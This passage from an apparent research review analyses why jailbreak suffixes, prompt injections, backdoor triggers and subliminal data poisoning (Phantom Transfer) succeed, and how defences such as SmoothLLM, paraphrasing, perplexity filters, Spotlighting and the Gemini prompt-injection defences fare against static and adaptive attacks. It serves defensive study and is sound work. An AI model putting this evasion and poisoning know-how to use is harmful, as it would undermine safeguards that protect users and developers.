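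Voting can weaken an attack even when the copies are unedited. Suppose a readable prompt succeeds on 40% of attempts because the model's answers vary. The chance that more than half of ten unedited copies succeed is only about 17%. To measure the effect of the edits, a researcher should therefore report the success rate for single edited copies, or run the same vote on unedited copies for comparison.

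To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that a suffix is "*k*-unstable", meaning that it fails only if at least *k* of its characters change. Their Llama 2 messages averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. At *q* = 5%, the defence changes eight characters in each copy. If *k* is 8, the attack fails only when all eight changes are in the suffix, which happens less than 1% of the time. At *q* = 10%, sixteen characters change, and the attack fails on nearly 80% of copies.

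In principle, testing a suffix at several values of *q* gives a rough estimate of how much of it can change before the attack fails. Real suffixes are unlikely to have a sharp limit, since some characters probably matter more than others. Recording which characters changed in each copy would show whether the attack fails mostly when a few particular characters change.

The judge also misclassified some replies in these tests. When *q* was large, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words and symbols, and Robey and colleagues note that several common judges count this reply as a jailbreak. With only a few copies, these errors sometimes raised the measured success rate as *q* increased.

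Such mistakes may help explain two results that seem to conflict. With 10% swaps and two copies, the attack on Vicuna still succeeded 13.9% of the time. A tie counts as safe, so both copies had to succeed, and a single copy must have succeeded at least that often. Yet when only the suffix was edited, the success rates were below 1%. These results are hard to reconcile unless editing the request as well produced replies that the judge misclassified.

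The edits also make the models' answers less accurate for ordinary users. With *q* at 5% and 20 copies, accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3% on Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% on Vicuna.

### Misspelling is different from rewording

A language model can usually recover a misspelled word from its context. If the reader who claims to be staging a play makes a few typing errors, the publisher's assistant will still understand the story. The fragments in an optimised suffix have no such context, so the model probably can't recover one that has been changed. If changing a few characters stops an attack that reads as nonsense, the attack most likely depended on particular tokens.

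Rewording can stop an attack for more reasons than random edits can. Suppose the reader gets the ending of the novel by asking in Elizabethan English. The question would probably still work with several misspellings, but a rewriter that put it into modern English would remove the style that made it work. An attack that survives misspelling but fails after rewording therefore probably depends on vocabulary, style or a particular instruction.

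The results partly fit this distinction. SmoothLLM nearly eliminated the success of GCG, but only halved that of PAIR on Vicuna and GPT-4. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) likewise describes character edits as effective against token-based attacks and moderately effective against readable ones. It proposes replacing character edits with changes that preserve meaning, while keeping SmoothLLM's vote.

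PAIR did much worse on GPT-3.5, where its success rate fell by a factor of 29. On Llama 3 8B, Huang, Hu and colleagues found that SmoothLLM lowered PAIR's success rate from 66% to 39%, almost exactly as much as paraphrasing did. Random edits can evidently weaken readable attacks a great deal, but that doesn't necessarily mean the attacks depend on their spelling. SmoothLLM's vote may account for some of the drop, and the edits also damage the request.

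### Evidence from inside the model

Editing an attack's text shows which changes make it fail, but not how the original text prevents a refusal. Researchers with access to a model's internals can study its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They can also change those numbers and see whether the attack still works.

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* traces the effect of GCG suffixes to a few fixed tokens that the chat software inserts just before the model's reply. A model passes information from earlier tokens to later ones through attention. When the researchers blocked attention from the suffix to those few tokens in 1,000 successful attacks, mainly on the small model Gemma2-2B, almost all the attacks failed. They also took the information those tokens had received through attention in successful attacks and copied it into failed attacks,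 most of which then succeeded.

At this point, the suffixes also contributed more than 1.5 times as much as other text appended to the same requests, including handwritten jailbreak instructions, while the request's own contribution nearly disappeared. Reducing the strongest 1% of contributions to a tenth of their size lowered the attack's success rate from 60% to between 9% and 24% on three models and reduced general ability by at most about two points. This intervention is a selective defence, and it also supports the view that the suffix works by contributing so strongly that the request has little effect.

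Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, asked why a suffix made for one request sometimes works on another. They made 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests on each of four models. Their measurements use the refusal direction, which is the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. Adding this direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes refusals of harmful ones less common. If **v** is the refusal direction, **a** the activation for a plain request and **a′** the activation for the same request with a suffix, then

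suffix push = **a** · **v** − **a′** · **v**.

A large push means the suffix has moved the activation away from refusal. Suffixes with a larger push transferred to more requests, and requests that were initially less aligned with the refusal direction were easier to jailbreak. Movement in other directions mattered less, and its importance varied by model. Similarity in meaning between the two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in whether a suffix transferred.

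More recent work points to the same part of the process. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) derived directions for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as honesty and deception, by comparing activations on stories about each. GCG suffixes shifted the safety-related directions towards their opposites. Reversing the shift suppressed harmful answers without making the models refuse harmless requests more often. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) finds that interfering with fewer than 2% of the attention heads it analysed is enough to switch off refusals in Llama 3 8B. Interfering with randomly chosen heads doesn't, so general disruption can't explain the result.

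These findings agree with the results of the input edits in two ways. The suffix's effect has little to do with meaning, which is consistent with the effect disappearing when a rewriter keeps only the meaning. Unreadable suffixes also work differently inside the model from handwritten jailbreaks, and random edits usually weaken them more than they weaken handwritten ones. The evidence comes mostly from GCG and from models with at most 13 billion parameters, so it may not hold for other attacks or much larger models.

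*Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) identifies a small set of connections whose removal brings back refusals. The most important components in that set attend to the developer's instructions, the request and the suffix together, which seems to conflict with the internal evidence that the request has nearly disappeared. The two results may be compatible, because a component can attend to a token and still take very little information from it. But they come from different methods, and the published results alone don't show whether they describe the same process.

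Combining the two kinds of evidence would settle some of the doubts about paraphrasing. An experimenter could measure how closely the activation aligns with the refusal direction for the plain request, the request with its suffix, and the paraphrase. If the paraphrase aligns about as closely as the plain request, the rewriter has probably just removed the suffix. If it aligns more closely, the rewriter has also made the harm more obvious. The same measurement on copies with edited characters would show whether the suffix's effect fades gradually as more characters change or disappears abruptly when a few particular tokens change.

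## Filtering and rewriting poisoned training data

Suppose the publisher trains its assistant on a purchased collection of questions and answers, and the assistant then names the same obscure novelist whenever a reader asks for a recommendation. Filtering or paraphrasing the readers' messages won't help, because they contain nothing suspicious. To find which feature of the training data caused the preference, an experimenter can remove or rewrite part of the data, retrain the model and check whether the preference remains.

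The experimenter still needs the four success rates described earlier, but each now requires its own trained model. Testing one of these models on more questions measures its success rate more precisely, but doesn't show how much that rate would change if the model were retrained. Filtering also leaves less data to train on, so the experimenter needs the random-removal control described earlier. As with a perplexity filter, catching the poison doesn't show which of its features the attack depends on.

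### Words, sentences and grammar as triggers

*Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) planted backdoors in text classifiers. In models that sort film reviews into positive and negative, the trigger was meant to produce the answer "positive" whatever the review said. The paper compared triggers made of rare words, a fixed sentence, and a sentence structure that puts a subordinate clause first. With the structural trigger, the model would classify "The ending is dull if you have read the book" as negative but "If you have read the book, the ending is dull" as positive.

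The defences in this study changed the reviews given to the trained model, not the training data, so they tested what the model had learned to respond to. Because Qi and colleagues chose the triggers, the experiment also shows whether this kind of test gives the right answer.

One defence deletes any word whose removal makes the text much less surprising to a language model. Another translates the review into Chinese and back. The last rewrites it with a very common sentence structure. The attack success rates for BERT, a widely used language model, on film reviews were:

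| Defence | Rare words | Fixed sentence | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Deleting outlier words | 40% | 81% | 98% |
| Translating into Chinese and back | 50% | 54% | 92% |
| Rewriting the structure | 58% | 66% | 62% |

Deleting outlier words had almost no effect on the structural trigger. Translation had little effect, probably because it often keeps the clauses in the same order. Only rewriting the sentence structure weakened the trigger much. Someone who didn't know the trigger could have worked out from these results that it depended on grammar rather than odd words.

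The results for structural rewriting are not enough on their own to support the diagnosis, because that defence weakened the rare-word trigger even more. The rewriting model presumably often dropped or replaced the inserted words. The diagnosis depends on the structural trigger surviving the other two defences.

Qi and colleagues also found that a structure worked better as a trigger if it was rare in the training data. The success rate was 89% for a structure found in about a third of the reviews and 97% for one found in 0.01% of them. This supports the view that the model had learned to respond to the structure itself.

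Both rewriting defences also reduced accuracy on normal reviews, even in a model without a backdoor, from 92% to 85% with translation and 82% with structural rewriting. Some of the attacks' remaining "successes" must therefore be ordinary mistakes. If mistakes were equally common on positive and negative reviews, they would account for less than half of the remaining success rates, so many of the triggers probably still worked.

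A perplexity filter on the training data would have done little to stop the structural trigger. The poisoned reviews had an average perplexity of 187, compared with 224 for normal ones, so a filter would have tended to discard normal reviews rather than poisoned ones.

### A preference carried by numbers

In Qi's experiment the researchers knew which feature they had planted. Subliminal learning is more puzzling, because a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025, and *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises their best-known experiment. A model instructed to love owls, called the teacher, wrote sequences of numbers. Cloud's team removed any that referred to the trait, then trained another copy of the model, called the student, on the rest. The student chose owls as its favourite animal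 48 percentage points more often than before.

A filter that searches for mentions of owls won't detect a teacher model's preference for owls in a list of numbers. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) looked for the places where such a preference changed the teacher's output. If two teachers with different favourite animals continue the same sequence, always choosing the most probable token, their outputs are nearly identical. The tokens at the few positions where they would choose differently are called divergence tokens. When the team stopped the student from learning from these tokens, most of the transfer disappeared.

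In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test on three models, with three animals for each. Divergence tokens made up about 10% of the data and were generally the best guide to which tokens carried the preference. They also tried data attribution, which uses gradients to estimate how much each token or example contributed to a behaviour. A small Qwen model taught to prefer dogs showed the full effect when it learned from only the 10% of tokens that attribution ranked highest. The ranking was less reliable for elephants, and they could not explain why.

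Removing whole examples worked less well than masking individual tokens. Weckbecker and colleagues suggest that the influential tokens are thinly spread over many examples, so scoring whole examples loses part of the signal, much as averaging perplexity over a long message can hide a suffix. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also found that the signal was concentrated in a few tokens. It measured how much a biased prompt changed the probability of each token in a sequence, compared with neutral prompts. When the bias was a preference for owls, the five most affected tokens accounted for 67% of the total change on average.

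A defender would struggle to use this finding. Identifying divergence tokens requires comparison teachers with other preferences, and a defender may not know what the attacker wants. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), existing methods of preventing subliminal learning also require the defender to know which trait is being passed on. An experimenter who planted the trait already knows what it is, and can still use the same methods for diagnosis.

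### One direction inside the model

Divergence tokens show where the signal is in the data, but not how a student gets from numbers to owls. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its activations. They calculated one vector for the teacher and one for the student:

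**v**(teacher) = average of (activation with the trait prompt − activation with a neutral prompt)

**v**(student) = average of (activation after training − activation before training)

As training went on, the direction of the student's vector moved closer to that of the teacher's. For students trained on numbers from a neutral teacher, the similarity stayed at about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction.

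Blank and colleagues then removed the teacher's vector while the teacher was writing the numbers, and students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference. Undoing the student's shift along its own vector after training removed more than half of the trait-related behaviour. The vectors therefore seem to account for most, though perhaps not all, of the effect.

This account fits the evidence on divergence tokens. A small, constant shift in the activations will change the teacher's choice of token only where two tokens were almost equally probable, which may be why so few tokens differ.

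*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the preference weakens or disappears if the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's message, changes between training and testing. This is harder to reconcile with the student having learned a vector, because a vector that acted in every context should produce the preference under either prompt. However, Blank and colleagues measured the student's vector on prompts like those it had trained on, so the student may have learned to apply the shift only in familiar contexts. Measuring the vector again under a different system prompt would test this.

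The effect may also depend on how the student is trained. Blank and colleagues found subliminal learning only with low-rank training (LoRA), which adjusts a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Training the whole model transferred steering vectors to some extent, but less consistently, and did not produce the preference.

### Whether paraphrasing stops the transfer

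Experiments on paraphrasing and subliminal learning seem to disagree because they reworded different things. Gisler and colleagues report that Schrodi's team reduced transfer of the trait by paraphrasing the prompt the student saw in training, so that it no longer matched the teacher's prompt. This result fits the evidence on changed system prompts, but it doesn't show that rewording the teacher's output would remove the trait.

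Gisler and colleagues tested whether a biased teacher could pass on the trait through its own paraphrases. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences about unrelated subjects. A judge model discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, and other filters removed words associated with the animal. The team trained a copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and compared it with a copy trained on paraphrases from a neutral teacher.

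The biased paraphrases raised the preference for dolphins by 19 points and for eagles by 11. The effect was only 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, and unclear for owls. When the original sentences insulted dolphins or eagles, the increases were similar, at 18 and 13 points. Because the paraphrases kept the original meaning, even when it was hostile to the animal, the preference must have passed mainly through the wording, unless the judge missed subtle changes in meaning.

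A defender who has a model rewrite suspicious data could therefore add a new bias while trying to remove an old one. The result doesn't show what happens when an unbiased model rewrites a biased teacher's text, which is the setup a defender would want, but a study of a related attack tested this.

### Filters that know about the attack

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, adapted subliminal learning into a data-poisoning attack that works on ordinary questions and answers. A model trained on the poisoned data comes to favour a chosen target, which in the main tests was Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The team asked each model about 50 versions of a question such as "What is your favourite country?" and measured how often it named the target, which they call the specific success rate. This rate averaged 0.25% for models trained on clean data,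 so almost all of a poisoned model's rate is due to the attack.

One of the filters looked for words that were unusually common in the suspect data, and another used GPT-5.1 mini as a judge. Each had a basic version and an "oracle" version that used more information than a real defender could expect to have. The oracle word filter compared the data with a clean version of the same dataset. The oracle judge received a description of the target and of how the attack worked.

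The team first ran positive controls, and the results were encouraging:

| Known attack | Word filter | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor marked by an unusual word (basic filters) | Caught 100% | Caught 100% |
| Data that gives a model Hitler's persona (oracle filters) | Caught 100% | Caught 100% |
| Data about Israeli dishes with a hidden effect (oracle filters) | Caught 0% | Caught 100% |

In a separate test, a GPT-5 judge given the relevant code caught every example from two attacks that hide information in harmless-looking answers, and it flagged none of the ordinary answers mixed in with them.

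Against Phantom Transfer, no version of either filter flagged more than 5.8% of the poisoned examples. The basic word filter flagged 4.1% to 5.1% of them, only slightly more than the 3.6% of clean examples it flagged. The basic judge flagged at most 1.2% of the poisoned examples but 7.8% of the clean ones. These filters could not tell the two kinds of data apart by whatever carried the preference.

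The success rates after filtering add little to this. Every example in the datasets was poisoned, so a filter that removed 5% left a slightly smaller dataset that was still entirely poisoned. Draganov and colleagues also found that the attack's strength depended on the proportion of poisoned examples, not their number. As a control, they removed 10% of the examples at random, more than any of these filters removed.

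Four other methods looked for unusual groups of examples, but the attack's success rates on GPT-4.1 mini remained between 30% and 82%. Such methods generally work best when a small amount of poison stands out from a clean majority, which this training data lacked.

The most informative filter was a classifier trained on poisoned examples for the same four targets. It sorted examples into five classes, one for clean data and one for each target, with 40% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. After filtering, the attack's success rate on GPT-4.1 mini was 34% for Catholicism, 56% for Reagan and 36% for the United Kingdom, but 0% for Stalin.

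The Stalin result suggests that the classifier detected a feature the attack needed, or one that often occurred with it. The classifier also recognised the Stalin examples best. The reduction in dataset size is unlikely to explain the result, because filtering left 9,346 examples for Stalin and 4,266 for the United Kingdom, where the attack still worked. Repeating the training and examining what the classifier responded to could help identify the feature.

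### Perplexity and poisoned reasoning traces

Developers also train models on reasoning traces, the written steps that lead to an answer. *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether perplexity could separate 100 poisoned traces from 100 clean ones. A threshold that caught 15% of the poisoned traces also removed 18% of the clean ones. The 3-point gap is smaller than its standard error of about 5 points, so the filter did no better than discarding traces at random.

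The poisoned traces were all about organic chemistry, while the clean ones covered physics, mathematics, biology and crossword puzzles. Chemistry may be more or less predictable than those subjects, which could hide a real effect of the poison. Comparing poisoned and clean chemistry traces would avoid this problem.

Chaudhari and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate how consistent each trace was. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 14% of clean traces, it caught 41% of the traces from a crude version of the poison but only 18% from a smoother one. In the main test, where the attack tried to make the model promote a textbook in answers about chemistry, both versions succeeded about 79% of the time. The inconsistency that made the crude version easier to detect was therefore mostly a by-product that the attack didn't need.

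### Rewriting the poisoned answers

Draganov and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 mini paraphrase every answer in the Phantom Transfer datasets. They compared the results with those for random removal, and the retained shares below are calculated from the two success rates:

| Model | Target | 10% removed at random | Answers paraphrased | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Catholicism | 64% | 44% | 69% |
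| GPT-4.1 | Reagan | 80% | 60% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | Stalin | 33% | 8% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | United Kingdom | 50% | 44% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Catholicism | 66% | 32% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Reagan | 78% | 24% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Stalin | 59% | 22% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | United Kingdom | 36% | 52% | 144% |

The paper calls the reductions from paraphrasing and the oracle judge "marginal", but the success rate for Reagan on GPT-4.1 mini fell by 54 points. With 50 questions per rate, the standard error of that difference is about 8 points, so the choice of questions can't explain the drop.

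The increase for the United Kingdom is much less certain. Its standard error is about 10 points, and random removal had already shifted the success rate by 10 points from the 46% measured before any defence. The paper's other measure, the neighbourhood rate, also suggests noise. It counts every answer that names the United Kingdom or Ireland, so it can't be lower than the specific rate for the same answers. Yet after paraphrasing, the neighbourhood rate was 40% and the specific rate was 52%. The two rates must come from different sets of answers, which evidently varied a good deal.

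Across the four models and four targets, the average success rate was 56% with random removal and 36% with paraphrasing. The 20-point difference has a standard error of about 7 points. Paraphrasing therefore removed roughly a third of the effect, or somewhat less compared with the undefended runs, which averaged 51%. The oracle judge's average of 48% is too close to the control to show that the judge made any difference.

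It is reasonable to call the protection "marginal", since a developer would hardly accept a success rate of 36% when clean data gives almost zero. But paraphrasing did remove a third of the effect, which matters for diagnosis because it suggests that the wording of the answers carried part of the preference and something that survived paraphrasing carried the rest.

The remaining part could be in the content. A paraphraser that rewords a list of three things to bring to a party will usually keep the same three things. It could also be in wording that the paraphraser left alone, because many of the answers were only a few words long. In one printed example, the answer names the author of *Jane Eyre*, and the paraphrase only adds "By" before her name. Measuring how much each answer changed, and training separately on the most and least changed ones, would help distinguish these possibilities.

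For the United Kingdom, an obvious hypothesis is that British vocabulary carries most of the preference. In another printed example, the paraphraser turned "bin liners" into "trash bags". Under this hypothesis, such changes should have weakened the attack, but paraphrasing did not weaken it on GPT-4.1 mini. That is some evidence against the hypothesis, though one example doesn't show how often the paraphraser made such changes.

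### Shared associations or a model's own quirks

Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn similar associations during pretraining, the first stage of training. Many models might link a certain tone or framing to Britain, even if no single word reveals the link. This would explain why answers written by Google's Gemma 3 could influence OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It would also fit the finding that open-ended questions carried the preference better, since they leave more room for a distinctive style. But the team says it is still an open question which features cause the effect.

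Blank and colleagues explain why subliminal learning usually fails to transfer between models. Different models represent the same concept differently, so the traces that a preference leaves in a list of numbers have little effect on another model. In their account, a steering vector can also have effects that many models share. Number sequences may carry mostly model-specific traces, while ordinary answers may carry both model-specific and shared ones. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) similarly notes that transfer between models is possible when the questions cover a broad range of subjects.

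Draganov and colleagues tried to reproduce their attack with steering vectors and mostly failed. Success rates stayed below 20% in most settings, even on the broader neighbourhood measure. They had taken the vector from a small Gemma 3 model and trained a larger Gemma 3 and a model from another family, so on Blank's account the model-specific traces should not transfer well. That doesn't explain the whole failure, because the steered text openly praised the target, which other models should have been able to learn from. Draganov and colleagues call the result confusing.

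Paraphrasing could help test whether the poisoned answers carry both traces specific to the teacher and associations that models share. Rewriting the answers with a different model should remove many of the teacher-specific traces but keep more of the shared associations. Paraphrasing should then weaken the attack more when the student is a copy of the teacher than when it comes from another model family. If the attack weakens equally in both cases, the teacher-specific traces probably contribute little to it.

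## What changes when the attacker adapts to the defence

A static test shows which property an existing attack relied on, but a redesigned attack might not need that property. In an adaptive test, the attacker looks for such a redesign by studying the defence or by searching again with the defence in place.

### Three results of adaptation

In the earlier example, a reader asks for the novel's ending in Elizabethan English, and the request stops working when a second model modernises every message. This static result suggests that the archaic style mattered. The reader then learns about the defence and tries again.

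The reader may find archaic phrases that the second model leaves alone. In that case, the attack has recovered while still relying on style, so the static diagnosis was right and the defence had removed only some of the style.

The reader may instead drop the archaic style and claim, in modern English, to be staging a play. The attack then works again, but by a different method. The original message used archaic style, but the reader doesn't need it to get the ending.

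The reader may also find that nothing they try works as well as the original, so the attack stays weakened. Either the attack works only with archaic style, or the reader has missed an alternative that would work.

The success rate rises whether the attack recovers by the same route or a different one, so the experimenter has to look at what reached the assistant. If the modernised message still contains archaic phrases, the attack may still depend on them. To check, the experimenter can delete those phrases by hand and run the attack again. If it now fails, it was using the same route. With a suffix, the equivalent test is to measure how much of the property remains after the defence, then remove the rest another way.

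Running the adapted attack without the defence shows whether it works in general or only when the defence is present. Repeating the original search without the defence, but with the extra time the adapted attack had, shows how much of the recovery came from searching longer.

### Guessing what a tokenizer was trained on

In membership inference, an attacker tries to work out whether a particular dataset was part of a system's training data. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, do this using only the tokenizer. (This is Nishita Jain, who did not work on the 2023 baseline study.)

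A string becomes a token in a BPE tokenizer only if it is frequent enough in the training text. Common words are frequent enough whichever websites the developer uses, so they reveal little about which sites were included. But if the vocabulary includes the surname of an obscure fictional detective, and one fan site uses that name constantly, the site was probably in the training text.

The attack therefore measures

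rare-token share = (rare tokens in the dataset) / (all tokens in the dataset).

To decide which tokens are rare, the attacker trains 8 to 20 "shadow" tokenizers on similar text and counts how many contain each token. The attacker then compares the dataset's rare-token share with the share expected from shadow tokenizers that never saw the dataset. The full score includes two other measures of rarity.

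Jain, Upman and Gowda tested the attack on 4,133 websites, half of which were members, meaning they were in the training text. They report the attack's accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of members that the attack correctly identifies against the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members, at every score threshold. The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, with ties counting as half. If two members score 9 and 4 and two non-members score 6 and 2, the member scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

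One defence deletes the tokens that are most distinctive of the member datasets. The retained share below is the AUC's distance above 0.5, divided by the same distance without the defence:

| Attack | AUC | Retained share |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack, no defence | 0.822 | 100% |
| Original attack, tokens deleted | 0.548 | 15% |
| Same rarity measures with new weights | 0.653 | 48% |
| New measure based on fragmentation | 0.694 | 60% |

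The static result is correct for the original attack, which did rely heavily on the deleted tokens. The reweighted attack recovers by the same method. It still relies on rare tokens, but presumably gives more weight to those that the defender left.

The fragmentation attack instead exploits the defender's deletion of tokens. When the defender deletes a token, any text that used it splits into smaller pieces, so a member dataset that relied on the deleted tokens will break up more than a dataset that didn't.

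The defence may have created this second route. An earlier attack by Tong and colleagues, which measures only how compactly a tokenizer encodes a dataset, had an AUC of 0.509 on undefended tokenizers with the same vocabulary size, barely better than guessing. The two attacks may differ in other ways, so the best check would be to run the fragmentation measure on undefended tokenizers.

Jain, Upman and Gowda conclude that a defence can remove one feature without removing the underlying signal, which here is the dataset's influence on the vocabulary. Deleting tokens removes one trace of that influence but leaves others.

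Another defence randomises the order in which the tokenizer merges pairs. The adapted attack's AUC stayed between 0.710 and 0.712 at every level of randomness tested, which suggests that the attack doesn't depend on merge order. An earlier attack that did use the order scored no better than guessing. However, 0.71 is well below 0.822, so either randomising has some effect at every level tested, or the runs differed in another way, such as the number of shadow tokenizers.

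A third defence deletes every token that occurs fewer times than a set minimum. With a minimum of 64, the original attack had an AUC of 0.609 and the adapted attack 0.761. With a minimum of 256, the adapted attack had an AUC of about 0.591. The defence still weakened the adapted attack, and weakened it more when it deleted more rare tokens, which is good evidence that the attack depends on rare tokens. But the stricter defence deleted about 115,000 of the 200,000 tokens, so it may have changed much else.

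Another result shows why the original attack needs as much tuning as the adapted one. With a vocabulary of 80,000 tokens and a minimum of 32, the adapted attack had an AUC of 0.823, compared with 0.750 for the original attack and no defence. The original attack was probably poorly tuned, because the team chose new weights for the defended tokenizers but used fixed ones for the undefended tokenizers. The defence itself is less likely to have helped, since an attacker with an undefended tokenizer could approximate the deletion themselves and should do about as well. Comparing a tuned attack with an untuned baseline exaggerates how much performance the adapted attack recovers.

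### Five input defences on Gemini

Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports static and adaptive results for the same defences. In the main comparison, a user mentions a passport number and later asks Gemini 2.0 to summarise a calendar invitation. The invitation contains a hidden instruction from the attacker to copy the number into the event's description. An attempt succeeds only if the model makes that change, which a simple rule can check. A model is unlikely to do this without the instruction, so the attack success rate is probably close to the attack effect.

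The team used three automated attacks. TAP and Actor Critic have language models write and revise the injected text, while Beam Search adds a string of random-looking tokens. With no defence, the attacks succeeded 100%, 97% and 99% of the time, respectively.

The team optimised the static attacks on the undefended model and the adaptive ones with the defence in place. Five of the defences act on the input. One is paraphrasing, and the others are:

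- In-context examples explain prompt injection to the model before it reads the invitation.
- Spotlighting places special markers throughout the invitation and tells the model not to trust instructions between them.
- The warning comes after the invitation and tells the model not to reveal private information.
- The perplexity filter has a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts.

Each cell gives the static ASR, then the adaptive one:

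| Defence | TAP | Actor Critic | Beam Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context examples | 68% → 98% | 46% → 60% | 34% → 67% |
| Spotlighting | 75% → 82% | 18% → 82% | 13% → 65% |
| Paraphrasing | 77% → 95% | 53% → 31% | 18% → 5% |
| Warning | 1% → 11% | 6% → 8% | 0.2% → 0% |
| Perplexity filter | 99.8% → 62% | 65% → 75% | 98% → 68% |

Static tests can overstate how well a defence works, as they did with Spotlighting. Adding its markers cut Actor Critic's success rate from 97% to 18%, but the rate rose to 82% when the attack could adapt. These rates don't show how the adapted texts succeeded. To find out, an experimenter could compare the kinds of appeal in the old and new texts, and test the new texts without the markers.

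The attacks differed more clearly against paraphrasing. TAP recovered almost completely, perhaps because its instructions are in ordinary language, which a rewriter preserves. Beam Search stayed weak, which would make sense if its random-looking string depends on exact tokens. The search may also have stalled, since its best adapted text appeared after 12,519 queries, the lowest count for Beam Search in any of the study's results, and the rest of the search apparently found nothing better.

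Of the five defences, only the warning held all three attacks to 11% or less. The DeepMind team think it did better than the in-context examples mainly because it comes after the injected text. If so, the attacks may depend partly on the injected text coming last. But the warning also forbids revealing private information, which is what these attacks try to make the model do. Testing the same words before and after the injected text would separate the two explanations. The team also suspect that the warning is overfitted to this simple attack and might do worse against one with several steps.

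The static tests also involved a little adaptation, because for each defence the team reported whichever of an attack's texts worked best with that defence in place. TAP's 77% under paraphrasing therefore means that at least one of its texts survived well, but the typical text may have lost much more of its effect. For diagnosis, the average over all the texts would be more informative than the best one.

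### When adapting makes an attack worse

The study also tested three defences that check the model's response. Across all eight defences and three attacks, the adaptive version of the attack did at least as well as the static one in 16 of 24 cases.

An attacker who knows about those defences could still reuse the old text, so the lower success rates of adaptive attacks can't mean that the defences are stronger against such an attacker. TAP's old texts succeeded 99.8% of the time with the perplexity filter in place, so its adaptive rate of 62% must reflect a worse search. The higher of the two rates is the better estimate of what an attacker can achieve.

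The DeepMind team suspect that a defended model sometimes gives the search poor feedback, as obfuscated gradients do for images. Feedback was a problem even without a defence. In one experiment, the probability that Gemini would make the harmful change was hardly correlated with how often it did so, so a search guided by that probability would often keep the wrong text.

Attack texts optimised against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, which the team had trained on examples of prompt injection. When the team ran TAP again on Gemini 2.5, the new texts succeeded 95% of the time in the calendar scenario and 54% in a similar email scenario. The older texts covered more tools and kinds of private data, so the tests aren't strictly comparable. Even so, the team say they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the new search.

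Beam Search, by contrast, failed completely in the calendar scenario and succeeded 4% of the time in the email scenario. Training therefore seems to have weakened attacks that use random-looking strings much more than those that use readable instructions, though a better search for such strings might narrow the gap.

### Twelve defences that failed

Of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked in October 2025, some add instructions to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some use a separate detector, and some rely on a check whose details the attacker isn't supposed to know. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, compared with the near-zero rates mentioned earlier.

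The team checked the successful attacks by hand, because an automated search exploits whatever its scoring rule rewards. In one case, the search learned to raise its score without achieving anything meaningful. Adaptation can therefore undermine the assumption that a judge's errors cancel out. A search that uses the judge's score will tend to find answers that the judge gets wrong, while a fixed attack is not optimised to produce them.

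On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model carries out tasks with tools, Nasr and colleagues compared one fixed attack with their search. These are some of the results:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Repeating the user's request | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
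| PIGuard (a detector) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (a hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so researchers can't use it to learn about the defences on that model. As with Falcon in the retokenization test, there is no attack effect to remove. The search does produce an effect, so researchers studying newer models may need an adaptive attack to have something to diagnose.

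As noted earlier, extra instructions in the prompt made no measurable difference to which types of attack succeeded. This is consistent with adapted attacks working the same way as the original. The static attack probably failed because of its particular wording, and other attacks of the same general type still worked. But the types are broad, and two attacks of the same type may depend on different features.

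Spotlighting may have had a real effect on GPT-5 Mini, where the search's success rate fell by 28 points. With 80 scenarios, the standard error is about 7 points, so the choice of scenarios is unlikely to explain the drop. But the search varies a lot between runs, and the team ran it only once per scenario. They believe that a larger budget would also break the defences on GPT-5 Mini.

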